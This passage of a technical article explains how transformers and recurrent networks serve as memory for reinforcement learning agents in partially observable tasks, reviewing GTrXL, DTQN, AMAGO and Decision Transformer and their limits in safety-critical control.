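# Transformers as memory for reinforcement learning agents: what they gain over recurrent networks and how far safety-critical control can rely on them

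## Why do agents need memory, and how does attention provide it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions to take. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In many tasks, such as robot navigation, the agent can observe only part of its situation at any moment, so it has to act partly on what it observed earlier. The usual memory has long been a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the past in a fixed number of values. The transformer, the neural network architecture behind modern language models, instead keeps a record of each past step and compares the present step with those records.

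The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Training aims at a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps ahead counts as 0.86 now (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from that state under its policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. Some algorithms learn $Q$ and pick the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods also train a value estimate (the critic) to make the adjustments to the policy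 (the actor) less noisy.

All of this assumes that the agent has something to use as $s$. In a Markov decision process, the standard model, the agent sees the full state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the chosen action. Earlier steps then add no useful information, so an agent without memory can be optimal.

### When one observation is not enough

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the states, actions, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ and rewards of a Markov decision process, but the agent cannot see the state. It receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o|s',a)$, which depends on the state it has reached and the action that led there. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with a robot in an office building where many corridor junctions look alike.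 If the robot chooses each action from its latest observation alone, it does the same thing at every junction that looks the same. Randomising its choices helps a little, because it gives the robot some chance of acting correctly at each junction.

Active Match, a task from 2018, is a clearer example of the problem. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2019) used it to test agents' memory. The agent moves through a 3D world with a first-person camera and must first find a coloured cue. It then passes through a phase with apples, which give reward but are unrelated to the cue. At the end it faces several sensors and earns the task reward only if it picks the one next to the cue's colour. An episode lasts 450 to 600 steps. Two episodes can show exactly the same image in the final phase but require different actions because the cue was,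 for example, red in one and blue in the other, so the agent cannot determine the right action from the current frame alone.

The simplest remedy is frame stacking, which combines the last few observations into a single input. Four frames were enough for DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent, to play many Atari games, since a few frames show which way a ball is moving. But *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) points out that the method covers only dependencies inside the stack. In one of the paper's tests, a T-Maze, a cue at the start of a corridor indicates which way the agent should turn at the far end, 75 steps later. The agent needs to remember only one bit, but a four-frame stack loses the cue within a few steps.

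### Belief states and histories

There is an exact answer to what an agent should remember. It should keep a belief state: a probability for every possible hidden state, given everything it has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into the new one,

$$b'(s') = \eta \, O(o|s',a) \sum_{s} T(s'|s,a)\, b(s),$$

where $\eta$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

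Kaelbling and colleagues work through a row of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent starts out equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief, the probability of being in each cell, is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again and still does not see the goal. This is informative, because an agent in cell 2 would probably have reached the goal by now, and the updated belief gives cell 4 a probability of 0.736.

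A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, which means no further detail of the past would help the agent choose better. It also takes only one number per state however long the episode lasts, an advantage that *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses. But updating the belief requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks, and a sum over all states, which is infeasible when the state includes the positions and velocities of everything in a room. Murphy calls computing the belief and the policy that follows from it "wildly intractable".

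So learned agents mostly start from the history, the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step. The history contains everything the belief would contain, in raw form, but it grows too large to manage. *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs* (2024) notes that a policy listing an action distribution for every possible history would need memory that grows exponentially with time. With only 10 possible observations and 4 actions, the list would already have $40^{11}$ entries at step 10, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$. A neural network avoids the list by computing a useful summary from the history, and training determines what that summary contains.

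*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) trained recurrent networks only to estimate $Q$ from histories, without ever supplying the belief as a target, and found that their internal states still encoded information about it. This is encouraging, but it does not show that a network computes the belief correctly in every situation, and the training objective rewards the network only for what helped predict return in the situations it met.

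### How recurrent networks remember

A recurrent network reads the history one step at a time. At each step, it combines a vector called the hidden state, $h$, with the new observation to produce the next hidden state. The policy takes $h$ as input in place of the standard model's $s$. In the simplest design, the same matrix of learned weights multiplies the hidden state at every step. If this matrix shrinks vectors even slightly, the trace of an old observation decays exponentially, and if it stretches them, the hidden state grows without bound.

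The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, reduces this problem by adding gates and a second vector, the cell state $c$. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that scales another vector entry by entry (written $\odot$). One step of an LSTM runs as follows.

1. From the new input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the network computes a forget gate $f_t$, an input gate $i_t$ and an output gate $o_t$. Each is a weighted sum plus a learned constant (the bias), which a sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1.
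2. From the same two vectors it computes a candidate $u_t$, the new content that it might store.
3. It updates the cell state: $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t$.
4. It produces the new hidden state: $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state and uses one gate to control both how much old content it keeps and how much new content it adds. In the version given in *Recurrent neural networks* (2024), each entry of the new hidden state is a weighted average of the old entry and a candidate, and the gate sets the weights. At a gate value of 0.9, the unit keeps 90% of the old content and takes 10% from the candidate. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.

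The third step of the LSTM determines how long a memory lasts. If a unit's forget gate stays at a constant value $f$, the contribution of an input is multiplied by $f$ at each step, and so by $f^k$ over $k$ steps. An agent in Active Match might have to remember the colour for roughly 250 steps. Over that span, a forget gate of 0.99 keeps $0.99^{250}$, or about 8%, of the signal, while a gate of 0.999, less than 1% higher, keeps about 78%.

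Real gates vary with the input, so a network can in principle hold a forget gate very close to 1 after storing something important and lower it later. Different units can also forget at different rates. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) estimates each unit's timescale from its average forget gate over a set of test sequences, which at least makes the fading measurable in a trained network.

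The same product of gates also weakens the error signal during training. Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network by unrolling it over the sequence, comparing its outputs with the targets, and passing the error backwards through every update. Along the cell state, the error that reaches a step 250 updates back has passed through 250 forget gates. With gates at 0.99, only 8% of the signal that would teach the network to store the cue remains. Practitioners often cut the sequence into segments to save computation, and no error signal passes between segments.

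Training often fails to push the gates up to 0.999, and Gu and colleagues explain why. The slope of the sigmoid at output $f$ is $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 at a gate value of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999, so the same error moves the gate's input about 250 times less at 0.999. Gates that need to be near 1 therefore learn most slowly. They also start far from 1. With a bias of zero, gates begin around 0.5, and even the common trick of setting the forget bias to 1 gives a timescale of only about 3.7 steps.

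Chrono initialization helps by drawing the forget biases so that the units' timescales spread out up to a chosen maximum, $T_{\max}$. A bias of $\log 249$, about 5.5, sets the gate to 0.996 and the timescale to 250 steps. The scheme also sets each input bias to the negative of the forget bias. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that this makes the LSTM's two gates add up to 1 when the hidden state is zero. The GRU has this property by construction because it uses a single gate. Choosing $T_{\max}$ requires knowing roughly how long the memory must last.

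Gu and colleagues instead added a second gate that can push the first one further towards 0 or 1, so that a forget gate of 0.9 can act as 0.99. They combined it with starting values spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a copying task with sequences of length 500, the standard LSTM made no progress, while the modified one solved the task. The modified LSTM also came close to the best possible score on Active Match, where a plain LSTM agent had failed in earlier work. Recurrent memory in these tasks was therefore limited partly by training, and a fair comparison with transformers has to use well-tuned recurrent networks as its baseline.

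### How self-attention remembers

With self-attention, the network stores vectors for each past step instead of keeping a running summary. At the present step, it computes a weighted average of the stored vectors, with weights that depend on how well each stored step matches the present one.

Three learned matrices produce the ingredients. From the vector that represents a step (its embedding), the first matrix computes a query, the second a key and the third a value. This "value" is simply stored content and has nothing to do with the value function $V(s)$. The score of a past step is the dot product of the present step's query with that past step's key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query vector; the division keeps training stable. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing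 by the total. For all steps at once, Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, write the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the individual steps.

Suppose that, of ten stored steps, one has a scaled score of 4 and the other nine have 0. The exponential of 4 is about 54.6 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the matching step receives a weight of $54.6 / (54.6 + 9)$, or 0.86, and each of the others gets less than 0.02. The output is almost a copy of the matching step's stored content. In Active Match, training could shape the matrices so that the agent's query in front of the sensors matches the key of the step when the cue was in view, and the returned value carries the colour.

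The matching step would get a weight of 0.86 whether it was the previous step or the oldest one, because its age does not enter the calculation. The weight does depend on the number of competing steps. With the same score of 4 among 499 zeros, it falls to about 0.10, and the score would have to rise to about 8 to bring it back to 0.86. Stored steps compete for weight instead of decaying over time, so attention that concentrates on the relevant step in a short history can spread across many steps in a long one unless the scores separate the relevant step more strongly.

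A working transformer adds several things to the bare formula:

- **Causal masking** sets the weight of every later step to zero. During training the network processes whole recorded sequences, and without the mask it could use observations that the agent had not yet received when it acted.
- **Position encoding** supplies the order of the steps. The weighted average comes out the same if one shuffles the stored steps, yet an agent that opened a valve and then closed it is in a different situation from one that did the reverse. Some encodings mark each step's absolute position, others its distance from the present, and through them age can enter the scores after all.
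- **Heads** are several attention operations side by side, each with its own three matrices. One may retrieve a colour while another retrieves the last known position of an obstacle.
- **Layers** repeat the whole procedure. Each layer applies attention and then a small feedforward network to every step, so later layers can compare steps using what earlier layers have already retrieved.

### The direct path and its price

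In a recurrent network, a cue from 250 steps ago has to survive 250 updates before it can influence the present action, whereas a transformer can retrieve it through one weighted average. In training, the error signal can travel back by the same direct path instead of through a product of 250 gates. This direct access is the core of the argument for attention as a memory. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same argument, that attention does not have to compress the whole past into a hidden state of fixed size.

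The direct path carries little error signal to a stored step whose weight is near zero, so training has to find some use for the cue by chance before it can strengthen the connection. The path also exists only for steps within the context window, the stretch of history that a transformer can attend to directly. A step that has dropped out of the window gets a weight of exactly zero, whereas an LSTM might still hold a faint trace of it.

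Storage is the first cost. In their main experiments Parisotto and colleagues used 12 layers, each of which kept vectors of 256 numbers for 512 past steps. That makes about 1.6 million stored numbers. An LSTM layer with 256 units carries 512 numbers, at step 10 and at step 10,000 alike. (Stacked layers can relay information from further back than any single layer sees, in this network from up to 6,144 steps, but the relay runs through intermediate steps and is no longer one direct look.)

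Attention computes a score for each pair of steps, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. With a causal mask, each head in each layer computes about 500,000 scores over 1,000 steps and about 2 million over 2,000 steps. An agent in operation can store the old keys and values and compare only the newest query with them, so each decision needs only one comparison per stored step. The computation per decision still grows until the window is full, while an LSTM's stays constant. A controller that must act every few milliseconds therefore has to meet its deadline with the window full.

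### Where the training data come from

The same memory can behave quite differently depending on how the agent acquired it. In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, sees the result and uses it to improve its policy. On-policy methods learn only from data gathered by the current policy, while off-policy methods can also use data from other policies, such as older versions of the agent. Early in training, an online agent makes many bad choices, which are harmless in a simulator but often unacceptable on a real machine.

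In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded interactions and cannot try out actions itself. The recordings may come from policies of any quality. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), which defines this setting for POMDPs, identifies generalising to states unlike those in the data as the setting's main challenge. Memory makes this harder, because an agent that conditions on its history can meet a familiar observation after a history unlike any in the recordings.

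Imitation learning uses no reward. The agent learns from recordings of an expert to reproduce the expert's actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, does this by ordinary supervised learning. Murphy notes that a policy can closely match the expert in situations the expert visited and still go badly wrong when it runs by itself, because its own small errors lead it into situations the expert never entered. If the agent has memory, those errors also become part of the history on which it bases its next action.

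### Long horizons and safety-critical control

In work on agent memory, a long horizon means hundreds to thousands of steps. How much time that is depends on how often the agent acts. At 0.1 seconds per step, the step length in one of Murphy's examples, the 75-step corridor of the T-Maze lasts 7.5 seconds and a 512-step window holds about 51 seconds. At 100 decisions a second, the same window holds about 5 seconds. If an agent is reported to remember for 500 steps, we therefore need its control rate to know how long it can remember on a real machine. We also need to know whether the agent only had to recall something or had to learn which early action led to a reward much later. The formal definitions of memory length and credit assignment length distinguish these two abilities.

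A control task is safety-critical when a wrong action can cause serious harm, such as injury, death or the destruction of expensive equipment. Agarwal and colleagues consider offline learning more practical for such tasks because it needs no interaction with the environment. This avoids the danger of exploration during training, but the trained policy could still act dangerously once it controls the machine.

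A warehouse robot that acts ten times a second might see a worker step behind a shelf and, 25 seconds later, reach the other end of that shelf, where the view is the same whether or not anyone is there. This is the same problem as Active Match, with a worker in place of the coloured cue. If a worker is behind the shelf in one run out of a thousand, a robot that always forgets still acts correctly in the other 999. Its forgetting will barely affect its average return unless the designer has attached a very large penalty to the collision or set a separate limit on expected harm, as in a constrained Markov decision process.

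## How is a transformer trained as an agent's memory?

Direct access to old steps was not enough to make transformers work as memory. In *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017) tested agents on multi-armed bandits, where each of several levers pays out with its own unknown probability. A good agent tries the levers for a while and then keeps pulling the one that has paid best. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, random choice earns about 50 payouts, and an LSTM agent earned 83.5. An agent with a transformer as its only memory did no better than random choice. It also did no better than random on randomly generated Markov decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions, and extra layers and heads did not help.

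Mishra and colleagues suspected that the architecture was at fault. An agent learns what an action does by comparing a state with the one that followed it, and they thought a pure lookup was poorly suited to comparing neighbouring steps. Their own agent combined attention with convolutions, which merge each step with earlier ones at fixed distances. It matched the LSTM on this bandit and beat it on the longest one. Without the attention layers, the agent did as well on the bandits, but in the decision processes it reached only 73% of the best achievable reward over 100 episodes, against 94% for the full agent. So attention was useful in the decision processes once convolutions handled the order of events.

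Later agents learned using attention without convolutions over time, so the architecture cannot have been the only problem. Much of the progress came from rearranging the layers and changing the training procedure.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder than supervised learning

Transformers are hard to train even in supervised learning, where the dataset is fixed and every example comes with a correct answer. So researchers usually start with a small learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), raise it slowly and lower it later. Parisotto and colleagues found that such measures did not seem to be enough in reinforcement learning.

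An agent's data come from its own policy, so they change whenever the policy changes. The training targets also change, because the agent learns partly from its own network's value estimates. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) adds that a policy improves at an unpredictable rate, which makes it hard to choose when to lower the learning rate. It also warns that reinforcement learning tends to train a large network for much longer than its small, shifting dataset can support.

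Training is also difficult because agents often need to learn simple reactions before memory helps them. In the Active Match task, an agent that cannot yet walk up to a sensor never collects the reward that would teach it to remember the cue's colour. A newly initialised transformer passes the current observation through many layers of random weights, which makes these simple reactions harder to learn.

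Attention can also become unstable after the agent starts to succeed. A language model learns many patterns of looking back through a text, but an agent may need to attend to the same earlier step every time, so training keeps raising that step's attention score. Grigsby and colleagues found that the resulting very large scores can destabilise the network, a problem known as attention entropy collapse (entropy measures how widely the attention weights are spread). Tasks that need hardly any memory also cause it, because attention narrows to the latest steps.

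### GTrXL: the cached memory

Parisotto and colleagues at DeepMind developed Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), which made transformers trainable as memory in online reinforcement learning. It takes its cache from Transformer-XL, a language model from the same year, and changes how information moves between layers.

The network trains on segments of 95 steps. Each layer also keeps the vectors that it received as input at the previous 512 steps. When a new segment arrives, the layer computes queries only for the new steps, but it computes keys and values for the cached steps as well:

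$$\tilde{E} = [\,\text{StopGrad}(M),\; E\,],$$

where $M$ holds the cached vectors, $E$ holds those of the current segment, and the brackets join the two end to end. StopGrad lets the numbers through and blocks the error signal on its way back. Without it, training would have to keep all the intermediate results of the earlier segments in order to pass errors through them. Once the cache is full, the network discards the oldest vectors, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes.

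This weakens the argument from direct access. If the colour cue in Active Match appeared 250 steps ago, its vector is in the cache and the agent can look it up. The error signal can adjust the present query and the matrices that turn the cached vector into a key and a value. But it cannot reach the earlier computation that produced the vector, so the vector must already contain the colour for some other reason. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) describes an alternative that passes a few memory vectors from each segment to the next and lets the error signal flow back through them.

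The cache also requires a different position encoding. A cached step moves further into the past with every segment, so a fixed label such as "step 12 of the segment" would soon be misleading. GTrXL instead encodes the distance between two steps. Each attention score is the sum of four terms: how well the query matches the stored content, how well it matches the distance, and two learned biases, one toward particular contents and one toward particular distances, that apply regardless of the query.

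### GTrXL: the reordered layers and the gate

In the standard design, a layer adds the output of each submodule (attention or feedforward network) to that submodule's input and then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the entries of each vector to a common mean and spread. In a 12-layer network, an observation therefore passes through 24 normalisations before it reaches the policy. Parisotto and colleagues moved the normalisation to the submodule's input. For the attention submodule, the change is from

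$$Y = \text{LayerNorm}(E + \text{Attention}(E))$$

to

$$Y = E + \text{ReLU}(\text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(E))),$$

where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Now $E$ has a path through the whole network on which nothing transforms it. If the submodules put out values near zero at the start of training, the policy receives roughly the current observation and can learn simple reactions first. Parisotto and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why the change helps.

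GTrXL then replaces the plain addition with a gate. With $x$ for the submodule's input and $y$ for its output after the ReLU, the best version works like a GRU:

$$\begin{aligned}
r &= \sigma(W_r y + U_r x) \\
z &= \sigma(W_z y + U_z x - b_g) \\
\hat{h} &= \tanh(W_g y + U_g (r \odot x)) \\
g(x,y) &= (1-z)\odot x + z \odot \hat{h}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $r$ is the reset gate, $z$ is the update gate and $\hat{h}$ is the candidate. A GRU applies its gates from one time step to the next, whereas this gate works from one submodule to the next within a single time step. The gate at each submodule has its own weights.

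The constant $b_g$, which Parisotto and colleagues set to 2, controls how open the gate is at the start. If the other terms in the second line are near zero, then $z = \sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, so the gate passes on 88% of $x$ and mixes in 12% of the candidate. Information from older steps can enter only through $y$, so the agent starts out nearly memoryless and learns to open the gates where memory helps.

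The value of $b_g$ matters because the signal passes through the gates in sequence, so the fractions they keep multiply. Parisotto and colleagues tested it in a four-layer network, which has eight gates. If the candidates contributed nothing, $0.88^8$ or about 36% of the original signal would survive all eight gates with $b_g = 2$. With $b_g = 0$, each gate would pass half and only 0.4% would survive. The real figures are higher, since the candidate also contains some of $x$. In ten runs with each setting, the agents with $b_g = 2$ learned much faster.

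### How GTrXL compared with an LSTM

The main test was DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in first-person 3D worlds. A score of 100 means human performance and 0 means random actions. All the agents below except MERLIN trained for 10 billion steps with the same on-policy algorithm. For the last column, Parisotto and colleagues drew 25 random training settings in a separate test, Memory Maze, and counted how often the training loss grew without bound. In Memory Maze, an agent has to find an apple and then return to it repeatedly from random places.

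| Agent | Parameters (millions) | DMLab-30 score | Score with each task capped at 100 | Diverged in Memory Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 3 layers | 9.25 | 99.3 | 84.0 | 0% |
| Transformer-XL | 28.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| Transformer-XL, reordered | 28.6 | 107.0 | 87.4 | 16% |
| GTrXL with a simpler output gate | 34.9 | 112.8 | 87.8 | 12% |
| GTrXL with the GRU-type gate | 66.4 | 117.6 | 89.1 | 0% |
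| Thin GTrXL | 22.4 | 111.5 | – | – |
| MERLIN, at 100 billion steps | – | 115.2 | 89.4 | – |

Most of the gain over Transformer-XL came from moving the normalisation, which raised the score from 5.0 to 107.0 without adding parameters. The GRU-type gate added another 10.6 points. A gate that scaled down $x$ but left $y$ unchanged scored only 51.2, lower than using no gate. This fits the idea that the current observation needs a clear path through the network.

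GTrXL's lead over the LSTM is 18.3 points on the plain average but 5.1 when each task's score is capped at 100, the human level. So most of the lead came from tasks in which the agent was already better than a human. The lead was largest on the eight tasks that Parisotto and colleagues classed as memory tasks, and GTrXL was also slightly ahead on the others. GTrXL scored about the same as MERLIN, an agent that reads from and writes to a separate memory store, with a tenth of the training steps. But MERLIN was also trained with a different algorithm and an additional objective, so we can't tell from this comparison which memory is better.

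Plain Transformer-XL never diverged but learned almost nothing on DMLab-30, so a stable loss doesn't show that an agent is learning. With only 25 runs, zero divergences is also compatible with a true divergence rate of up to about 11%. The Memory Maze results are more informative. GTrXL was the only design to reach human performance there within 2 billion steps, and it did so in 10 of its 25 runs.

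Numpad, another of their tests, makes heavier demands on memory. A simulated robot rolls over a square grid of pads and has to press them in a hidden order. Each correct pad earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one resets the sequence. After completing the sequence, the robot can repeat it for more reward until the episode ends at step 500, so a high return requires remembering the order. The LSTM did badly on grids of 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4. GTrXL did much better on all three, though its performance also dropped at 4×4. Training the LSTM for twice as long did not close the gap.

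Parisotto and colleagues built the thin GTrXL to test whether this was due to attention or simply to a bigger network. It scored 111.5 with fewer parameters than the other transformers in the comparison, so the gate's extra parameters do not explain its advantage over them. But the thin version is still 2.4 times the size of the LSTM, and Parisotto and colleagues report no LSTM of equal size. A single recurrent baseline of 9.25 million parameters is not enough to separate the effect of attention from that of network size, especially as Gu and colleagues had shown how much a better gate improves an LSTM.

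### Learning Q-values from a window

GTrXL was trained on-policy. In *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022) combined a transformer with off-policy Q-learning so that the agent could reuse old experience. Their two-layer network, DTQN, reads the last 50 observations and estimates $Q$ for each possible action.

To act, the agent needs only the estimates for the latest observation. In training, the network also learns from the estimates at every earlier position in the window. The loss, which Esslinger and colleagues write without a discount factor, is

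$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(r_i + \max_{a'} Q'(h_{i+1},a') - Q(h_i,a_i)\Big)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the history up to position $i$ in the window and $Q'$ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the targets steadier. Because of the causal mask, one pass through the network yields all $k$ estimates.

DTQN had to learn from more than the last position to do well in Memory Cards, a version of the children's game with five hidden pairs. At each step the agent sees one card and has to guess where its partner is. DTQN succeeded in 90% of cases, but in only 9% when it learned from the last position alone. On most of the tasks, DTQN also learned faster and more steadily than DRQN, an equivalent agent with an LSTM.

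Esslinger and colleagues also tested GTrXL's modifications, but their results disagree with those of Parisotto and colleagues. Averaged over three tasks, the plain transformer succeeded in 88% of cases and the version with GRU-type gates in 89%. Success fell to 75% with the reordered normalisation alone and to 80% with both changes. Depth may explain the difference, since a signal passes through only 4 normalisations in a two-layer network but 24 in a 12-layer one. However, the algorithms and tasks also differed, and most of the drop came from one navigation task with large variation between runs. The reordering helped in Parisotto and colleagues' training setup, but it may not help every agent.

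Arora and Kumar (2025), in *Bi-directional Recurrence Improves Transformer in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, later ran DTQN on 23 tasks, including a series in which the agent must find a coloured beacon and then go to the matching flag. On the beacon tasks, its average success rate was 95% on a 5×5 grid, 57% at 7×7, 30% at 9×9 and 9% at 13×13. They replaced the feedforward part of each layer with a GRU that reads the window in both directions. Reading backwards uses no future information because the window contains only observations the agent has already received when it acts. Success at 13×13 rose to 33%, and in the largest of the tasks with a key and a door it rose from 11% to 80%.

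The hybrid did worse on other tasks, such as Memory Cards, where it scored 76% against DTQN's 86%. Still, the large gains lend some support to Mishra and colleagues' earlier suspicion that attention benefits from being paired with a component that processes steps in order. Nearly all of these tasks use small grids, which Arora and Kumar acknowledge may not represent continuous control of real machines.

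### Training on whole episodes

DTQN uses only the last 50 observations. AMAGO, the agent of Grigsby and colleagues, trains on entire episodes, also off-policy. This had been impractical because off-policy actor-critic agents usually have separate memory networks for the actor and the critic, plus slowly updated copies that supply the targets. Every update has to run the sequence through several of these networks.

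AMAGO runs the sequence through one transformer, whose output feeds two small networks, the actor and the critic. Earlier attempts to share a sequence model this way were unstable. One danger is that the actor's objective rewards high value estimates, so if its error signal could alter the critic, training could raise the estimates without improving the actions. Grigsby and colleagues stop that signal from altering the critic and otherwise train the transformer, actor and critic together.

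AMAGO also had to lengthen the horizon over which the agent values rewards. With the common discount factor of 0.99, a reward 250 steps ahead counts for only 8% of its size, however good the memory is. AMAGO uses a factor of at least 0.999, which raises this to at least 78%. Learning with such a high factor is usually unstable, so the network learns value estimates for many discount factors at once. At least some of them are likely to provide a usable learning signal at any point in training.

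Existing modifications for on-policy transformers did not work in this setting. Grigsby and colleagues added normalisation and rescaled the weight matrices to counter attention entropy collapse. When they removed these and their other refinements, keeping only the shared network, training collapsed in 9 of the 39 tasks in POPGym, a benchmark for agents with memory. The complete agent remained stable in more than 120 runs.

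On nine POPGym tasks that depend heavily on recall, AMAGO's average score was 0.999 on a scale where 1 is the best earlier result, and the strongest earlier agent, which used a GRU, scored 0.19. That agent trained on-policy, so the difference reflects both the memory and the algorithm. To separate the two effects, Grigsby and colleagues also tested AMAGO with a GRU. They credit the off-policy updates with a general improvement and the transformer with the large gain on recall. AMAGO also solved a T-Maze of 10,000 steps. On simulated robot-arm tasks, however, success on new tasks fell slightly as the context window grew, possibly because the network had more irrelevant detail to rely on.

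### Decision Transformer: imitation with a target return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) learns offline, from recorded episodes, without estimating values. It treats control as a prediction problem, much like predicting the next word of a text.

1. For every step of a recording, compute the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode, without discounting.
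2. Arrange the recording as a sequence of return-to-go, state, action, return-to-go, state, action and so on.
3. Train a transformer with a causal mask to predict each recorded action from the last $K$ steps of this sequence.
4. In operation, enter a desired return as the first return-to-go. After each action, subtract the reward received. If the target was 100 and the first action earned 3, the next target is 97.

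According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users usually ask the network for a higher return than the task can yield, to push it towards its best behaviour. The network therefore starts from an input that never occurred in training.

Trained on recordings of simulated walking robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 points, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-learning, a leading offline method that keeps its value estimates low, averaged 63.9, and plain behaviour cloning averaged 46.4. On four Atari games, Decision Transformer was well behind conservative Q-learning in one and comparable or better in the other three. These are poor tests of long memory, because the walking robots receive their joint positions and velocities directly and the Atari agents used only 30 or 50 steps of context.

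Chen and colleagues also asked whether Decision Transformer was just imitating the best recordings. They trained a policy to imitate only the top 10% of the data. On recordings of a mediocre walking policy, this did about as well as Decision Transformer, scoring 65.9 against 67.6 for one robot and 78.8 against 74.0 for another. Imitating the top recordings is not a practical substitute, because finding the right percentage requires trying the policies out. But the result suggests that much of Decision Transformer's success on such data comes from picking out good behaviour that is already there.

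Selecting whole episodes is not enough when the best behaviour is spread across several. Suppose that in the recorded data, one robot drives from A through junction B into a dead end, and another drives from C through B to the goal. Q-learning can pass the high value of B back to A and find the route from A to the goal. Decision Transformer has no example of a high return from A and must extrapolate. Chen and colleagues did obtain shortest paths on a small graph from random walks, so some recombination is possible. Still, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem, trajectory stitching, the central limitation of the approach and covers several variants that try to overcome it.

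A different problem arises when returns depend on chance. Suppose one action always earns 5, while another earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recording with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a network given a target return of 10 will gamble, although the safe action earns five times as much on average. For a warehouse robot, the fastest recordings might be those in which it cut a blind corner and nobody happened to be there. A high target return would then make the robot cut blind corners.

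### World models and adaptation in context

A transformer can also serve as the memory of a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward from the history and a proposed action. The agent can use the predictions to compare plans or to practise without acting in the real environment. Trajectory Transformer, which appeared at the same time as Decision Transformer, generates possible continuations of an episode and uses them to plan. TransDreamer keeps the structure of Dreamer V2, an earlier recurrent world model, but replaces its GRU with a transformer.

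A world model can learn from every observation, including those from episodes without reward. But the policy inherits the model's mistakes. If the model loses track of a worker behind a shelf, it will predict a clear aisle, and the policy will practise driving through it at full speed.

The other extension is in-context reinforcement learning. The agent's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new environment by using its memory of what has happened there so far. Mishra and colleagues let agents keep their memory across two episodes in the same unfamiliar maze. In large mazes, the agent with attention and convolutions needed 141 steps on average to find the goal the first time and 106 the second, while an LSTM agent needed 180 and 151. The maze's layout is part of the environment's hidden state for such an agent, so the same training covers both memory and adaptation.

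AMAGO learns to adapt by maximising reward over the whole period, while Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to imitate recordings of another agent's learning process. When Grigsby and colleagues compared the two on a task with a hidden key and door, Algorithm Distillation took several thousand steps longer to reach its final performance, because the recordings limit how quickly it adapts. Both forms of in-context learning have the drawback that the agent's behaviour can change during operation without anyone changing the network.

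### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Decision Transformer has the most visible follow-up work. *Spiking Decision Transformers* (2025) adapts it for low-power control, while *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* and *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) change how the desired return guides the network. Researchers are also still developing online training. The hybrid of Arora and Kumar builds directly on DTQN, and *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) cites a successor to AMAGO for learning many tasks at once. GTrXL has also been used in safe reinforcement learning.

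The newer designs use more than a longer window to extend memory. A Decision Transformer takes only the last $k$ steps as input, so *Decision Titan* (2026) adds a long-term memory that keeps learning while the agent operates.

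## Do transformers remember longer than recurrent networks?

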